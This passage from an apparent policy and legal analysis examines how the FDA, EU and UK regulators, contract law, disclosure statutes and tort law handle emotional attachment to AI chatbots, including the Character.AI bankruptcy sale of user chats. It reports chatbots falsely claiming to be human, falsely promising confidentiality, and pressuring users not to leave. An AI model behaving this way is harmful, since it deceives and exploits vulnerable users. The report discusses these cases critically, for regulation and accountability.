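By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. Most need a prescription and treat one named condition. Many people in trials of such products improve with a placebo, so companies usually compare the device with a sham version. The FDA briefing describes a good sham as one that matches the device in ease of use, time spent and everything else except the therapy.

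Comparing a therapeutic chatbot with one that only makes small talk is a sensible way to find out whether the therapy works, but it could conceal the effects of attachment. If both chatbots are equally warm, and people in both groups come to depend on them and see less of their friends, the comparison will show no difference. The trial would have to measure dependence separately, and preferably include a third group without a chatbot.

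### The committee's imaginary chatbot

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI in mental health. The agency had not authorised any such product, so its staff described a hypothetical one. The patient was an adult with major depressive disorder who was having crying spells under stress and had repeatedly refused therapy. A clinician would prescribe a chatbot based on a large language model that imitated conversation with a human therapist, and the patient would use it alone at home.

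The committee thought that such a device could reach people sooner, particularly in rural areas and other places short of therapists. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly because a physical illness or drug use might be causing the symptoms. It also wanted the patient and clinician to agree on a plan in case things got worse. Other suggestions included a single-tap button for reaching human help and automatic reminders of what the device was for and how long to use it.

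The committee doubted that a waiting list, which the Therabot trial used, was an adequate comparison. Members wanted companies to study how time spent with the chatbot relates to symptoms, since a patient who talks to it constantly might be getting better or worse. They also suggested monitoring and limiting screen time, and said the label should warn about overuse and make clear that the system is not a human therapist.

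The FDA then asked about selling the device without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression by itself, and extending it to several conditions related to sadness. The committee was more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. The summary of this part of the discussion lists "the development of unhealthy parasocial relationships through anthropomorphizing the chatbot" among the risks, alongside worsening symptoms and self-harm. So the agency's advisers have identified attachment as a possible harm of a medical device, but one that nobody sells. The meeting's chair, Ami Bhatt, had said at the start that it would not focus on the general AI tools that people already use.

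The approved minutes, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), record that Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described patients whose parasocial relationships with AI undermined their goal of spending more time with people. Committee members listed overuse or dependence among the risks of the prescription version too, and wanted monitoring after launch to cover patterns of use and possible overuse.

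Bhatt asked Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth built Therabot, whether reminding users that a chatbot is not human stops them from anthropomorphising it. Jacobson said Therabot's design continuously signals that it is a tool, not a person. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders could not overcome automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine produces. He said regulators might have to limit what such systems are allowed to do.

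Jacobson agreed, but said that a therapeutic bond is to be expected and that a well-designed system should direct it towards treatment and away from companionship. This is more realistic than expecting patients not to form a bond. A reviewer could also check whether the chatbot encourages patients to practise with other people and whether use falls as symptoms improve, though falling use could reduce revenue for a maker that charges a monthly subscription.

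For children and adolescents, defined here as anyone aged 21 or under, members wanted large trials run by specialists, limits on use and continuous oversight by a clinician. They were strongly uncomfortable with any version that a young person could buy without a prescription.

### Arguments over the wellness boundary

At the hearing, Thomas Hull, a clinical psychologist at Slingshot AI, presented Ash, an app already on sale for people with stress or relationship problems. He argued that well-designed products of this kind can remain low-risk under existing policy and don't need detailed new rules. When John Torous, a committee member, asked how the company separates wellness from medical use, Hull said it tells users repeatedly, before and during use, that Ash cannot diagnose them and that they must combine it with professional care.

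Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, said that the categories overlap and that a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her argument is the stronger one because a disclaimer shows only what the company wants users to do, not what they are telling the app.

Sneha Dave, who runs Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic illnesses, urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. She said many young patients use them for mental health support without evidence that they are safe or effective. Her proposal would cover the products most likely to produce attachment. But her argument is based on how patients use companions, and the FDA would probably need a change in the law to act on it unless it could show that the makers intended a medical use.

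### Two axes, and no place for attachment

In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. On its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. It also takes no position there on whether its existing powers would be enough.

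The paper would place each function of a device on two axes. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), an account by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four positions on the activity axis. A function may give information without directing anyone, such as a heart attack risk score, or it may direct action, such as by strongly urging someone to go to hospital. It may also take action itself, either under a clinician's supervision or entirely alone.

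The consequences axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on an incorrect output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although both only provide information. The agency may also rank functions for patients higher than similar ones for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

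Several of the paper's ideas suit chatbot conversations well. The FDA would judge how directive a reply is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more personal and specific, even without words like "should". The agency would also look at whole conversations, because a chatbot can begin with general information and gradually move to telling the user what to do.

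But neither axis, as these three accounts describe them, covers attachment. The consequences axis starts from an incorrect output, so, like tests of single replies, it would miss harm that builds slowly without any one message being wrong.

Attachment could also make ordinary errors more dangerous, and the axes probably wouldn't capture that either. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the two axes with the usual way of assessing devices, by the likelihood and severity of harm. She reads the activity axis as standing for likelihood, because an error is more likely to hurt someone when people supervise the software less. Yet a chatbot that only gives information would rank low on that axis even if the user trusted it more than their doctor and acted on everything it told them.

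The paper's proposals for testing are closer to the subject. The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, with standard tests followed by confirmation in real or realistic care. Innolitics lists ten elements that the tests could cover. Under communication, testers would look at empathy, coercive language and automation bias, so a therapy chatbot that pressured a patient to keep talking could presumably score lower. The list also includes "emotional manipulation", but under keeping the device within its permitted scope, next to attempts to trick the software with hostile prompts. The term therefore probably refers to users pleading with the chatbot to break its rules, rather than the chatbot playing on users' feelings.

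The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. In principle, this would be an improvement for attachment, because dependence can take months to develop and a short trial may end too soon. But the three kinds of monitoring under consideration mostly examine the software. Makers would repeat the original tests, have clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watch for declining performance. A clinician reading the sample might notice a patient who talks about nothing but the chatbot, but none of the three would routinely reveal that the patient had stopped seeing friends. The agency should therefore also consider tracking overuse, as the advisory committee suggested.

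### What the comments asked for

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them. It argues that without such criteria, two makers could describe similar products differently, and reviewers would have no common standard. It also warns that sharp boundaries between risk levels would encourage companies to design around them instead of reducing risk.

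The Chamber opposes treating functions for patients as riskier simply because a patient is the user. It says, for example, that an app that collects information for a patient to discuss at a later appointment is much less risky than one that recommends changing a medicine today. That comparison is fair, but it assumes the patient has an appointment, and many people who confide in a chatbot don't.

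The business federation also wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before applying the axes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from another law firm, notes that the FDA's paper does not help developers answer this question. The question is decisive for companion apps and general assistants because the axes apply only to devices.

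Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups, by contrast, asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. This is hard to reconcile with the professional guidance described earlier, which treats AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility with the clinician who uses it.

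In an interview with MedTech Dive, Luis Gil Abinader, policy director of Generation Patient, repeated the call for more oversight of companions and chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. The discussion paper does not propose extending medical device review to either group of products.

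### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA has authorised no generative AI product for a mental health condition. In September 2026, Moen counted 1,614 authorisations on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices, none of them for such a product. The newest psychiatric product on the tracker, Motivista, received clearance in July 2026 for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but it is not conversational AI.

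Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI device. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that it had not, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reaches the same conclusion more cautiously. The consultancy Innolitics, however, counts a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as having a function based on a large language model. The disagreement may be about definitions. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as one that holds a conversation, but with a fixed protocol making the decisions and a clinician supervising it.

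Limbic's AI voice agent, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, has entered an FDA pilot called TEMPO without going through a full review. The pilot exempts companies from the requirement for authorisation before sale while they collect data from real patients. According to Moen, it covers depression and anxiety and requires devices to be used alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. The clinician could notice a patient's growing dependence, so the pilot is a good place to measure dependence.

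More specific rules may take a long time. The FDA's list for the current year includes guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments, but in an "under construction" section with no publication date. Covington notes that the main guidance documents took years to appear after an earlier discussion paper on AI devices, published in 2019.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

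The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's "intended purpose" by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. The American rule expressly adds design and the circumstances of distribution. A European regulator can still use a careless advertisement against a company, but has less evidence to use if the company words its claims carefully. In that respect, more of the European gap comes from the law itself.

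The regulation's introductory text also says that general-purpose software is not a medical device merely because people use it in healthcare, and that lifestyle and wellbeing software is not a medical device. Most general assistants, wellness apps and companion apps therefore fall outside medical device review, as they do in the United States.

Software that does qualify can face stricter treatment under Rule 11, which puts software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, the second of four levels. It rises to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or above. A chatbot that guides the treatment of depression could plausibly end up well above the minimum because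 of the risk of suicide. As with the FDA's consequences axis, the class depends on how bad a wrong decision could be and does not separately account for users' dependence on the software.

Great Britain has kept rules based on older EU directives, which place much standalone software in the lowest class, where makers largely certify their own products. In 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technology that explains when such a product counts as a medical device. Makers have to consider whether the product has a medical purpose and how much the software does. A digital leaflet about low mood would probably not qualify, but software that adapts depression treatment to the individual probably would.

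The MHRA also warns companies that a statement such as "this is not a medical device" does not help if they make medical claims elsewhere. This limits the most obvious way of avoiding the rules, but it does not affect a companion app whose developer makes no medical claims, even if users decide it is their therapist.

### One message to four products

Suppose someone who has been talking to a chatbot for several months types, "I've stopped taking my tablets and I can't see the point any more. You're the only one I can tell." The message contains a medical problem, a possible sign of suicidal thoughts and a sign of dependence. Under American device law, whether the chatbot has been reviewed depends on which product the person is using.

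The FDA would review a prescription chatbot like the one the committee imagined before anyone could prescribe it, probably through a De Novo request because no similar device exists. Reviewers would examine clinical evidence and the maker's plans for handling a crisis. The label would identify the condition the chatbot treats and include instructions, warnings and a summary of the trials. If the maker followed the committee's advice, the label would also disclose that the chatbot is AI and warn against overuse, and the prescribing clinician could see how the patient was using it.

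The maker would also have to tell the FDA if it learned that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or had malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. A bad answer about the tablets might lead to such a report, but the last sentence of the message would not. Dependence that leaves someone isolated but physically unharmed is hard to fit into those categories, so even the product with the most oversight could cause a lot of it without its maker having to file a report.

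The FDA does not review a wellness app for stress as long as the app's claims and risk stay within the wellness rules. Device law does not require the maker to report what happens to users or to give the app a medical label. Its only disclaimers are those the maker chooses to include or other laws require. The app may well have a system for detecting suicidal messages, but the FDA has not checked that the system works. One user mentioning medication does not make the app a device, but if it regularly advised people on their antidepressants, the FDA could treat that as evidence of a medical purpose. If the company began advertising the app as a treatment for depression, the same software would need authorisation.

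The companion app may hold the most information about this user, but it is the least affected by medical regulation. Its maker sells companionship, including a character that may say it will always be there, and makes no health claim. In practice, the app therefore faces no review, mandatory reports or labelling requirements under device law. Some states have passed separate laws that add duties for companion chatbots.

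A general assistant is in the same position unless its maker offers a particular function for diagnosis or treatment, in which case the FDA could regulate only that function. The assistant's reply might be good, since general assistants did better than companion apps in the tests of simulated adolescent emergencies described earlier, and their makers have their own reasons to handle such messages carefully. But most personal conversations with AI probably take place on general assistants, and if the reply is bad, device law does not require the company to tell anybody.

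## What users agree to when they confide in a chatbot

Where medical device law doesn't apply, a contract mainly governs the relationship between a chatbot's user and its maker. People accept a companion app's terms of service and privacy policy, usually by tapping a button, before they first talk to the character. Those terms still apply six months later, when they may be telling the character about a failing marriage or thoughts of suicide.

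### Consent in care

Informed consent in care should be a continuing conversation. Before treatment starts, the clinician explains what it involves, its risks and the alternatives, and checks that the patient has understood. They talk again if the treatment changes, and the patient can stop at any time.

The UK Supreme Court set out a demanding version of this duty in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which made it more likely that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks, including any that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant. Doctors don't meet this duty by overwhelming the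 patient with technical detail or routinely collecting a signature. Some American states still require doctors to disclose only what doctors customarily explain.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to tell clients early on how therapy is likely to go, what it costs and where confidentiality ends, and to give them a chance to ask questions. Clinicians often fall short of this, and a hurried one may just hand over a form to sign. But a client who suffers as a result can point to a standard that the clinician failed to meet.

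### Accepting the terms once

Contract law requires much less of a company. Courts usually enforce an online agreement if the company gave reasonable notice of the terms and the user did something to accept them, such as ticking a box. The company doesn't have to check that the user understood the terms, or even read them, which works tolerably well for a calculator app.

Consent under ordinary contract law works badly for a product that some users come to depend on. Many people would want to know about a risk of dependence before starting a medicine, but contract law doesn't require a chatbot company to mention such a risk. An honest warning would have to be tentative, since the best evidence comes from a single British experiment, but doctors often give tentative warnings.

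The system may also change after the user has agreed to it. Li and colleagues point out that companies continually update their models, instructions, memory features and rules, so a companion's personality and limits can shift. They recommend public logs of any changes that affect safety. A clinician who wants to change a treatment has to ask the patient again, but companies commonly reserve the right to alter a service and treat continued use as agreement.

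The terms can also change. Character.AI updated its privacy policy on 1 July 2026, while it was trying to sell its assets, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). After the company went bankrupt that October, the US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, wanted it to document earlier versions of the policy and how it had told users about the changes.

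*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites documentation in which Character.AI acknowledges that it trains its models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information. A therapist who wanted to use a patient's sessions in a textbook would have to disguise the patient or get permission. A chatbot user may have given permission for something comparable without noticing.

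Clearer terms would help only some users. *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025) describes interviews with people who used chatbots for emotional support. Those who knew more about the systems did not consistently worry more or less about privacy. Some understood the risks and accepted them in order to get help. Others worried but felt powerless, and one said, "There's nothing I can do about it." More information would do little for that person, who needs a real option to refuse.

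### Agreeing before the bond exists

Suppose a woman installs a companion app out of curiosity and accepts terms that let the company raise the price, alter the character and transfer her data. A year later she talks to the character every night, and the company does all three. She agreed to this in the sense that contract law requires, but she did so when she would have lost nothing by leaving, and she had little way of knowing what she would lose by leaving now. A trial session would not have told her either, because Kirk and colleagues found that the wish for companionship grew over weeks of conversations, not after a single one.

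People often make commitments that will change them, such as having a child, and their consent still has value even though they couldn't foresee everything. An adult who knows that she may become attached, and that the company may alter or sell the service, can reasonably accept those risks. So consent given before she is attached can cover her decision to start using the service. It is a poor substitute for her decision about a particular change a year later, especially if the company could have described that change to her then.

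An attached user who is asked to consent again has a reason to accept almost any new terms if refusing means losing the companion. Psychologists face a similar imbalance with their clients, and their ethics code deals with it partly by restricting the psychologist. Whatever a client has signed, psychologists must not exploit the client and must end therapy that the client no longer needs or that is doing harm.

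A similar restriction on companion apps could let users refuse a new use of their chats and still keep the character. EU data protection law already contains something like it. Consent may not count as freely given if a company makes a service conditional on a use of data that the service doesn't need. But companies can sometimes rely on legal grounds other than consent.

### What the disclosure laws require

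Lawmakers have mostly turned to the simpler remedy of requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, explains that under this law, a platform must tell users at least once every three hours that their companion isn't a person and "is unable to feel human emotion".

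According to the US Trustee's office, Character.AI's customers spend an average of two hours a day on the platform, so many of them would not reach a three-hour reminder on an ordinary day. The reminder mainly appears in very long sessions. Those sessions may matter most, but someone can also become dependent by using a chatbot for forty minutes a night.

California's law, passed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires a company to tell adults that a companion chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, repeat this at least every three hours along with a suggestion to take a break. A fifteen-year-old who signed up as an adult may never see these reminders.

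Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people, including general assistants. Under the Act's timetable, it has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". They must disclose this clearly and no later than the first interaction, but need not repeat it. The maker of an app advertised as an AI girlfriend could argue that users obviously know it is AI, so no notice is necessary. However, under the Act's introductory text, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant for them.

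The California rule for adults and the European rule address deception, so they do little for a user who already knows that the chatbot is an AI. The New York rule and the California rule for minors go further. They require the disclosure to be repeated every three hours, which would be unnecessary if the only aim were to inform users. Lawmakers evidently hope that repetition will weaken the user's bond with the chatbot or at least interrupt it.

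### Whether reminders work

Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, question this hope in a commentary in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. In the interview with Higley, Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. Several studies have found that people who feel connected to chatbots become strongly attached even though they know the chatbots aren't human.

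The two researchers also think reminders that a chatbot isn't human could backfire. Many people confide in a chatbot because they believe that, unlike a person, it won't judge or tease them. A reminder could reinforce that belief, and confiding in the chatbot may then strengthen their attachment to it.

Reminders could also cause distress. Campos-Castillo refers to research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which users feel supported by a companion but sad because they know it is artificial. For someone who has nobody else, a notice every three hours is a repeated reminder of what makes them sad. The researchers worry most that reminders might encourage suicidal thoughts in a user who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. Campos-Castillo bases this concern on press reports about two teenagers who died, and acknowledges that outside stress or mental illness could explain both their chatbot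 use and their interest in other realities. The concern is a good reason to test the wording carefully, but it is not evidence that reminders cause suicide.

These objections are slightly in tension. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, it is hard to see why a reminder would encourage them to confide or make them sad. The explanation is probably that people can know something without thinking about it at the time. Li and colleagues write that users may implicitly attribute a mind to a chatbot even when they explicitly know it is artificial. A reminder might then return their attention to what they know, which could hurt them but could also help them put the phone down. Researchers would have to measure whether reminders do more good than harm.

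The closest evidence is slight. Yun and colleagues showed users the hidden instructions behind their AI companions, and the users had mixed reactions. But that was a single, fairly dramatic disclosure, and a banner that people learn to swipe away might have no effect.

A company could run a proper experiment without much difficulty. It could randomly assign existing users to different wordings, or to a suggestion to take a break that doesn't mention whether the chatbot is human, and follow them for several months. Researchers would need to measure distress and dependence as well as minutes of use, since a user who leaves upset also uses the app less. Because New York's law took effect on a known date, researchers with a company's cooperation could also compare New Yorkers with users in a neighbouring state before and after that date.

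### The case for reminders

One argument for disclosure is that companion characters sometimes claim to be people. In November 2026 Andelka Phillips, a law lecturer at the University of Leicester, asked several chatbots whether they were human. Phillips reproduces their answers in *The Ticker Tape*. On Character.AI, a time-travelling character said she was human, and an Oscar Wilde character insisted that he was quite human and could feel pain. An adult would probably take Wilde's answer as part of the game, but a ten-year-old or someone having a psychotic episode might not. A notice from the company, separate from the character's lines, gives them a reason to doubt the claim.

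A chatbot on a different app, Nastia, told Phillips, "I'm not quite human, but I feel very much alive in here." A company could let its character say this and still meet a bare duty to disclose that its product isn't human. Some users already think that AI is sentient, and telling them it isn't human doesn't contradict that belief. A notice that the system is a computer program without human feelings addresses the belief more directly, though a company unsure about its system's moral status might hesitate to put this so flatly.

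The case for reminding users that a chatbot is software is strongest for young children, who may not already know this. Its value for teenagers is less clear, since some feel guilt or grief over a chatbot they know is software. For minors, California adds a suggestion to take a break, which may be more useful to teenagers than the reminder.

People with delusions are harder to protect with a notice that the chatbot isn't human. The notice might help someone who is just beginning to suspect that the chatbot is sending secret messages, but it is unlikely to change a firm belief. Someone who believes that a spirit speaks through the chatbot would agree that it isn't human. A warning that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and can encourage mistaken beliefs, would address the danger more directly.

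There is good reason, then, to keep a clear notice at the start and to forbid characters from seriously claiming to be human. Regulators should treat repeating the notice every few hours as an experiment. Even a perfect reminder would leave most of the consent problem unsolved, because users would learn from it what the system is but not that they may come to depend on it, that the company may change it, or who else may read what they write.

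### Why the conversations are not confidential

Chatbots can mislead people about whether their conversations are confidential. The consumer groups US PIRG Education Fund and Consumer Federation of America tested a Character.AI bot that posed as a therapist. It promised that anything they shared "stays just between you and me", as Jones recounts. The US Trustee's office described a similar case, in which a chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without the user's explicit permission. Yet the company's privacy policy, which the office called ambiguous, allowed it to transfer personal information if the company was sold.

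If a human therapist made the first promise, the law would back most but not all of it, because therapists can break confidentiality in some circumstances, such as when a patient is about to hurt someone.

HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers, and the companies that handle patient information for them. If a hospital supplies a chatbot to its patients, HIPAA may well protect what they type. The maker of a companion app is usually none of these things, so the same words typed into its product have no HIPAA protection, however medical they are. European data protection law, by contrast, gives health information extra protection no matter who holds it, including the maker of a companion app.

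Therapist privilege separately keeps what a patient says in therapy out of court. The US Supreme Court recognised it for federal cases in *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996, after a police officer who had shot a man refused to hand over notes from her sessions with a social worker. The court reasoned that therapy depends on trust, and that people would not speak frankly if they feared disclosure. But it limited the privilege to confidential communications with licensed psychotherapists, including licensed social workers, during diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot has no licence, and in a custody dispute, for example, one parent could ask the court for the other's chats.

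The reasoning in *Jaffee* seems to apply to chatbots, since their users also speak frankly because they feel safe. One could argue for a new privilege on that basis. But privileges hide relevant evidence, and chat logs are often the best evidence of what a chatbot did to someone. A privilege that belonged to the user, as a patient's does, would reduce this problem, because the user could waive it to bring a claim and the company couldn't invoke it to keep its product's replies secret. Lawmakers would still have to decide which conversations the privilege covers, since a user may ask a general assistant for a recipe and confess something in the same chat.

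For now, American users have to rely mostly on consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive promises, and children's privacy law, which bars companies from sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. Some states have broader privacy laws. Users find out how well these laws protect them when a company runs out of money.

### The sale of Character.AI's user data

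Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 while facing lawsuits from the families of users who had died or come to harm. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company announced that it wanted to sell or license substantially all of its assets. A bankruptcy court tries to raise as much as possible for a company's creditors, and a record of what millions of people have confided is valuable.

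US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of customers' personal information if the company has told them it won't pass it on. The sale must be consistent with that policy, or the court must consider the effect on privacy with help from an independent ombudsman. The US Trustee's office and a coalition of states asked for an ombudsman, and the court agreed. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a press release from Oregon's justice department, explains that the ombudsman advises the court on what any sale would mean for consumers' privacy. The post went to Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist.

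In mid-November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for its app, models, brand and user data. The bidder's offer, $10 million in cash and the assumption of some liabilities, would set the minimum for an auction. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examines the signed contract, which required a court order letting the chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises in the contract about users' consent, age checks and minors would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules after that.

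Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered the histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of which belonged to registered minors. Each chat was linked to the user's profile, internet address and any risk score the company had given that user. The attorneys general argued that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the data on. In its policy, the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money.

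The attorneys general also objected to the bidder, Smirks and Pangs, which was formed on 13 November, a day before it was selected. The contract named neither a parent company nor any investors. They asked the court to reject the company as the lead bidder, exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale, and impose conditions to protect everyone else.

In October, before the contract appeared, Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that the existing policy would bind a buyer unless consumers agreed to a change. But if the attorneys general are right about the contract, that protection would depend on the judge writing it into the order.

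Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company puts the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won certain legal claims and a separate licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property for $20 million.

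Character.AI denies selling user data to a data buyer. It says information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This benefits users attached to a character, because without the histories the character could lose much of what makes it familiar. But this doesn't explain why the buyer needs to be free to use the histories for anything else.

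The company also says it will not transfer any accounts belonging to under-18s, or the associated data, to Smirks and Pangs. That appears to meet one of the states' main demands, but the company can exclude only the accounts it has identified as belonging to minors. It is also unclear what happens to chats that a user wrote at sixteen if they are now nineteen.

The sale also includes models that Character.AI trained on users' conversations. Jones, who wanted the court to pause the sale, argues that deleting a child's chats doesn't necessarily remove what a model learned from them, and that someone may be able to recover personal details from the model. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had required companies to delete more than data. In 2022,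 for example, it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy any algorithms they had built with data improperly collected from children under 13. Destroying Character.AI's models could remove much of what the buyer is paying for, and perhaps the characters that adult users want to keep.

Leaving minors' data out of the sale would not protect minors who use the platform next year. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, as Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. But the states warned in October 2026 that such limits were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

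Saubestre thinks customers' data should at least not go to a buyer unless they opt in, since they accepted the privacy policy long before anyone contemplated a sale. That would be much better than relying on the old agreement. But users attached to a character might still have to choose between handing their confidences to a company formed in November and losing the character's history. The court could spare them that choice by allowing the transfer of histories only so that users can continue their conversations, and by barring the buyer from training on the histories or passing them on. The judge will consider the sale at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

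## Who is liable when an attached user is harmed

Many families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over a death or a breakdown, but no court appears to have found a company liable for such harm. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described families still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The best-known case settled before trial. For now, predictions about the rules have to rest on older law about cars, medicines and therapists, and on one judge's preliminary ruling.

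### What a claimant has to prove

Most of the American suits combine claims in negligence and strict product liability. In negligence, the claimant must show that the company owed a *duty of care* (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm), that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused harm of a sort the law compensates. In strict product liability, the claimant must show that the thing was a product, that its design, manufacture or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused such harm. They don't have to show that the company was careless. The details vary from state to state.

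Attachment makes a duty of care easier to establish, because it makes reliance on the chatbot foreseeable. OpenAI can hardly claim now that nobody expected adults to confide in software, because it helped run a trial that measured emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A company that sells virtual spouses could never have claimed this. But a company can foresee that users will become attached without foreseeing that one of them will die, and how much this matters depends on the court. Florida's courts, for example, ask whether the defendant created a general zone of risk, not whether it could have predicted the particular event.

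Courts use two main tests for design defects. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if its dangers outweigh its benefits, given the safer designs available. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died after months of talking to ChatGPT, rely on the first test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). That test suits users of a general assistant better than users of a companion app, because people who sign up for help with homework don't expect the product to become their closest confidant, whereas companion app customers are paying for that.

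Both sides could use the British experiment that varied a model's warmth to argue over whether warmth itself is a defect. A claimant could argue that users would lose little if the warmth were toned down, since they found the warmer versions no more helpful. The company could answer that those versions did no detectable harm to average emotional health. On that evidence, it would be hard to persuade a jury that warmth alone makes a chatbot unreasonably dangerous.

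Claimants would do better to challenge a narrower design choice, such as a character that pressures people not to leave or continues a romance after the user mentions suicide. The wellness app in the Harvard audit let users leave without pressure, which is useful evidence that a safer design is practical.

### The user's own choice

Causation is probably the hardest element to prove. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so they did not consider an earlier wrong to be the legal cause of the death. They made exceptions, for example where a hospital had custody of the person, and many courts now ask whether the suicide was foreseeable.

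A claimant can argue that attachment made the user's choice less independent. If a boy trusts one adviser above everyone else, that adviser's encouragement will influence him more than the same words from a stranger. The defendant can reply that loneliness or illness led to both the attachment and the death. Research on users in general can't settle this, but a jury only has to decide about one person, and the transcripts may show how that person's thinking changed from week to week.

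The company usually holds the transcripts, and a family that can't see them will struggle even to describe the defect. Garcia (2025), the mother in the Florida case described below, told a Senate hearing that Character.AI's maker had withheld her son's last messages from her, claiming they were trade secrets, although her complaint quotes an exchange from the day he died.

The last element, damage, includes death and physical injury, but American courts limit compensation for purely emotional harm. Mike, who lost his companion Anne when Soulmate closed, would probably have no negligence claim however deep his grief, and neither would someone who had gradually stopped seeing friends. The suits therefore concern the worst outcomes, and little can be learned from them about slower harm.

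### What a therapist owes

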